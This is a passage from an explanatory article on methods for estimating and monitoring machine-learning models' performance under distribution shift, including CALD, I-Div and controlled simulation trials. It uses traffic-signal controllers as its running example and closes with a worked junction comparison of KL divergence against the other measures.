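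The nuclear norm, which also accounts for how widely the predictions are spread over the classes, was the best measure overall. Each input's class probabilities form a row of a matrix with n rows and k columns. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, here divided by √(kn) for n ≥ k. With ten classes, it is 1 if every prediction is certain and the classes are predicted equally often. It falls to 0.32 if the classifier puts every input in one class with complete certainty, although average confidence would still be 100%. The nuclear norm's average R² was 0.98, and its rank correlation on the tissue images was 0.77.

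Those numbers are far better than anything KL divergence achieved on traffic, but the tasks were also easier to predict accuracy on. Many of the test sets contained the same images with blur, noise or other corruptions at five strengths, so accuracy fell in a fairly regular way. Converting the nuclear norm into an accuracy also requires a line fitted to labelled, shifted data, which Deng and colleagues got by artificially corrupting labelled images. The nuclear norm is less reliable when some classes really are much rarer than others, whereas the difference of confidences still predicted accuracy well in that situation.

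A newer method uses the expected class proportions to catch some confident mistakes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) measures how much probability would have to move between classes for a detector's outputs to match the class proportions in the training labels. If half of the training examples were targets but the detector now labels 80% of inputs as targets with complete certainty, at least 30% of its labels must be wrong, provided the true proportions are unchanged. An estimate based on confidence alone would put the error rate at zero. The method can't detect errors that leave the proportions unchanged, such as when half the inputs are targets and the detector labels every target as clutter and all clutter as targets.

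Another approach is to train a second model and count how often the two models disagree on test inputs. Whenever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. But two models can also agree and both be wrong. For example, two agents trained on the same CoinRun levels may both run past the coin. Disagreement between traffic-signal controllers is also harder to interpret than disagreement between classifiers, because two different choices of green light can lead to the same delay.

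Language models allow similar checks. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement to estimate, without labels, how likely an answer is to be right. When the language of the questions changed, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities that the models gave to their own words. *Legible Failures* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to detect when the model has mixed up facts from its prompt. Without retraining, the probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested under each of three shifts in the text, and on five of the six under two shifts at once.

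Applying these ideas to controllers takes some care, because the probability that many policies output for each choice isn't necessarily the probability that the choice is best. Controllers like the one in the MetaLight study estimate returns instead. Their average estimated return under test conditions would be a natural forecast of performance, but it would be least reliable in situations that training rarely included.

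Probes can also warn of failures while a policy is running. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. The user chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms. On unfamiliar tasks, the method met its targets in far more runs than two alternatives, and it gave no guarantee when the data couldn't support one. An alarm during a run could stop a robot before it drops something, but it is only available once the robot is in use.

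### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., November 2026) proposes CALD, a method that tries to react only to harmful changes in the inputs, because a monitor that raises an alarm at every change soon becomes a nuisance. CALD works on tabular foundation models, which are networks that take a table of labelled examples and some new rows, and predict the labels of the new rows without further training.

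CALD needs labelled data from familiar conditions, a batch of unlabelled test inputs and the ability to adjust the model's last layers. It records the model's predictions on the batch, then briefly trains the last layers to stay correct on a fixed set of familiar examples while contradicting those predictions. If the batch is also familiar, these goals conflict and the loss on the fixed examples stays high. If the batch is very different, the goals interfere less and the loss is lower. CALD repeats the procedure on 50 familiar batches and raises an alarm if the test batch's loss is lower than the losses of about 95% of them.

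The table shows how often CALD raised an alarm on two models, TabPFN and TabICL. For comparison, it includes maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard test for whether two samples come from the same distribution.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | MMD | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
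| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 34% | 8% | 13% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables Income | −3.1 | 100% | 2% | 58% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA | −4.5 | 46% | 73% | 3% |
| CivilComments | −7.4 | 91% | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | 100% | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | −12.4 | 68% | 100% | 99% |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 100% | 71% | 71% |
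| PACS | −27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues count a fall of more than 4.8 points as harmful. On the seven harmful shifts, CALD with TabICL raised an alarm 95% of the time on average, about as often as MMD (94%). On the other seven, its false alarm rate was 43%, still high but well below MMD's 83%. With TabPFN, CALD did worse on both groups, raising an alarm 77% of the time on the harmful shifts and 53% on the others.

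The 4.8-point threshold comes from a statistical bound, not a judgement about what matters. Bank Marketing and CelebA fall just short of it, but some users would want an alarm there. The alarms on Diabetes Readmission are harder to justify because accuracy went up.

Nguyen and colleagues also explain why no detector of this type can be perfect. A classifier's accuracy changes only if inputs it gets wrong become more or less common. If one group of correctly classified inputs replaces another, the features change but accuracy doesn't. Without test labels, a detector can't reliably distinguish this from a shift that changes accuracy. Their proof that the method works covers only very severe shifts, and its condition didn't hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it. In a simulated example, CALD rarely flagged a small harmless shift but did flag larger harmless ones.

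Importance Divergence, or I-Div, puts the model's losses into the measure itself. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Distribution Discrepancy by Sampling Transfer in Unlabeled Data*, define it as

I-Div = E_train[|w(x) v(x, y) − 1| × loss(x, y)],

where w is the density ratio and v is the test probability of the outcome given the input, divided by its training probability. The method needs labelled training data, the model's features and unlabelled test inputs. It estimates w from the features. Without test labels it can't estimate v, so it substitutes a value chosen to make the overall estimate more stable.

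If v is 1, as under covariate shift, I-Div without the absolute value would equal the change in average loss, by the covariance identity from earlier. The absolute value makes I-Div an upper bound on that change, but I-Div then doesn't show whether loss rises or falls. For the light and heavy moments in the earlier example, I-Div is 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 24 seconds whether the share of heavy moments rises from 20% to 50% or falls from 50% to 20%. Average delay rises by 12 seconds in the first case and falls by 12 seconds in the second.

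Zhao and colleagues report how well I-Div distinguishes training data from test data, where 50% is no better than chance. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, I-Div scored 43% and 37% on two new datasets with similar categories, while two other measures scored 100% on both. The classifier's accuracy on these datasets was 73% and 63%. I-Div therefore responds less than the other two measures to shifts that leave the classifier usable, although 63% could still be a serious loss, depending on the classifier's accuracy before the shift.

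I-Div rose as added noise reduced accuracy, but it hardly responded to adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to mislead the network, even though accuracy fell sharply. Zhao and colleagues find this reasonable because people can't see the changes, but it means that I-Div fails to predict performance on these images. The values also depend on the network. On eight unrelated datasets, where accuracy was at most 20%, I-Div scored at least 94% with one network and only 66–78% with another, so a threshold that works for one network may not work for another.

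Neither method can detect a change in outcomes that leaves the inputs unchanged, but new labels can help. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer only when they are likely to be right. With a 5% shift in outcomes, new labels brought the share of correct answers back to 91%, but only by roughly halving the number of cases the system answered.

### Controlled trials

Running the policy in a trial under the new conditions measures its performance directly. This requires a simulator or a real site, but no access to the policy's internals. The result also reflects any concept shift that the trial reproduces.

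Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, compare testing a policy under distribution shift to crash-testing cars. They run a trained policy in two groups of simulations and introduce the shift halfway through in only one of them. The effect of the shift is the change in the shifted group minus the change in the unshifted group. If delay goes from 30 to 55 seconds with the shift and from 30 to 32 without it, the shift added 23 seconds. With the same random seeds and a deterministic simulator, the unshifted group shows exactly what would have happened without the shift.

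They recommend ten seeds as a default. If delays vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, the difference between two averages of ten independent runs has a standard error of 2.7 seconds. An effect of 23 seconds would then be clear, but an effect of 3 seconds would not. Using the same seeds in both groups usually reduces this error.

When the experimenter can't control when a shift happens, as on a real road, Fujimoto and colleagues suggest plotting performance over time and forecasting the next 100 episodes with 99% prediction intervals. An average can hide a trend, since two controllers may both average 40 seconds over a month while one holds steady and the other rises from 30 to 50.

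Testing one policy measures its performance drop. Measuring the gap as well requires a comparison with a policy retrained for the new conditions, or at least with a sensible conventional one. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) tests policies that decide how many copies of an online service to run. A policy trained on randomly varying demand never missed its service targets when demand was constant, periodic or steadily rising, but had 13.7 violations with bursts of demand and 19.1 with sudden surges. Another learning algorithm had 8.1 violations with bursts, but ran more copies of the service throughout. A well-tuned fixed rule based on processor load avoided this trade-off between violations and extra copies, and the study concludes that such rules beat many learned policies under shift.

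The result of a trial applies only to the shifts it included. In the robot-hand tests that Wibowo and colleagues compiled, a method called PIE-G had a success rate of about 86% in training. The rate was 65% with easy colour changes and 60% with hard ones, and 71% with easy changes of camera position and 16% with hard ones. Without the hard camera test, the method would have seemed robust. Wibowo and colleagues therefore recommend that a claim of robustness state which part of the system changed, how and by how much, and whether the change came before or during use. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, separates changes made before the robot starts from changes that depend on what the robot has done so far.

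For a traffic controller, a useful report would give the traffic counts and their timing, any changes to detectors or signals, the number of training runs and simulated hours, and the spread of the results. It would also give the delay under a retrained controller in the same traffic. Other researchers could then calculate any divergence from those data and check how well it predicts the controller's performance.

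### One junction, three shifts

Suppose that queues come from the north in 60% of a controller's training moments, from the south in 20%, and are on the east–west road in the other 20%. The controller computes the same features for northern and southern queues. Delay averages 20 seconds with northern or southern queues and 80 seconds with east–west queues, so the overall average is 32 seconds. The controller's confidence is 95% for northern and southern queues and 70% for east–west queues.

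The table applies each type of measure to three possible changes, with v = 1 for I-Div. In the first, the northern and southern shares swap, perhaps because the controller now has to handle the evening commute. In the second, east–west queues rise to 30% of moments, and the other two fall in proportion. In the third, roadworks beyond the junction double the delay in east–west moments to 160 seconds, without changing how often any kind of moment occurs.

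| Measure | What it needs | Shares swap | More east–west queues | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(test ‖ train), inputs | Training and test inputs | 0.439 nats | 0.028 nats | 0 |
| D(test ‖ train), features | The same, plus access to features | 0 | 0.028 nats | 0 |
| Change in average confidence | The policy's output probabilities on both sets of inputs | 0 | −2.5 points | 0 |
| I-Div | Features, training delays and test inputs | 0 | 10 seconds | 0 |
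| Change in delay in a trial | The policy and a simulator or site | 0 | +6 seconds | +16 seconds |

KL divergence between inputs ranks the shifts in exactly the wrong order. The next three measures are correctly unaffected by the swap and change with the additional east–west queues, but only the trial shows the effect of the roadworks.

This example was chosen to be unfavourable to KL divergence, but a different delay would make KL divergence the more useful measure. Suppose southern queues cause 50 seconds of delay instead of 20, and the controller's features still don't distinguish them from northern ones. Swapping the shares now adds 12 seconds. The features, the confidence and I-Div still show no change, because measures based on a model's features can't detect a problem that those features don't capture. The input divergence of 0.439 nats is now a useful warning.

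### When KL divergence is still the better choice

Input divergence is the only measure in the table that doesn't require a policy, so a city can use it to group its junctions by their traffic counts before it has one. If the city has no simulator and buys a controller from a company that doesn't disclose features or probabilities, input divergence is one of the few measures it can use, preferably with timing and volume included.

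KL divergence also takes less work when many policies face the same conditions. Testing 20 controllers at 50 junctions with ten runs each takes 10,000 simulated hours, whereas 50 sets of traffic counts are enough to calculate the divergence between any two junctions. Those divergences can't show which controller is best, but they stay comparable when the company updates its software, while features, confidence and I-Div can all change with the neural network even if the traffic hasn't. An engineer could use the divergences to choose a few varied junctions and run the simulations there.
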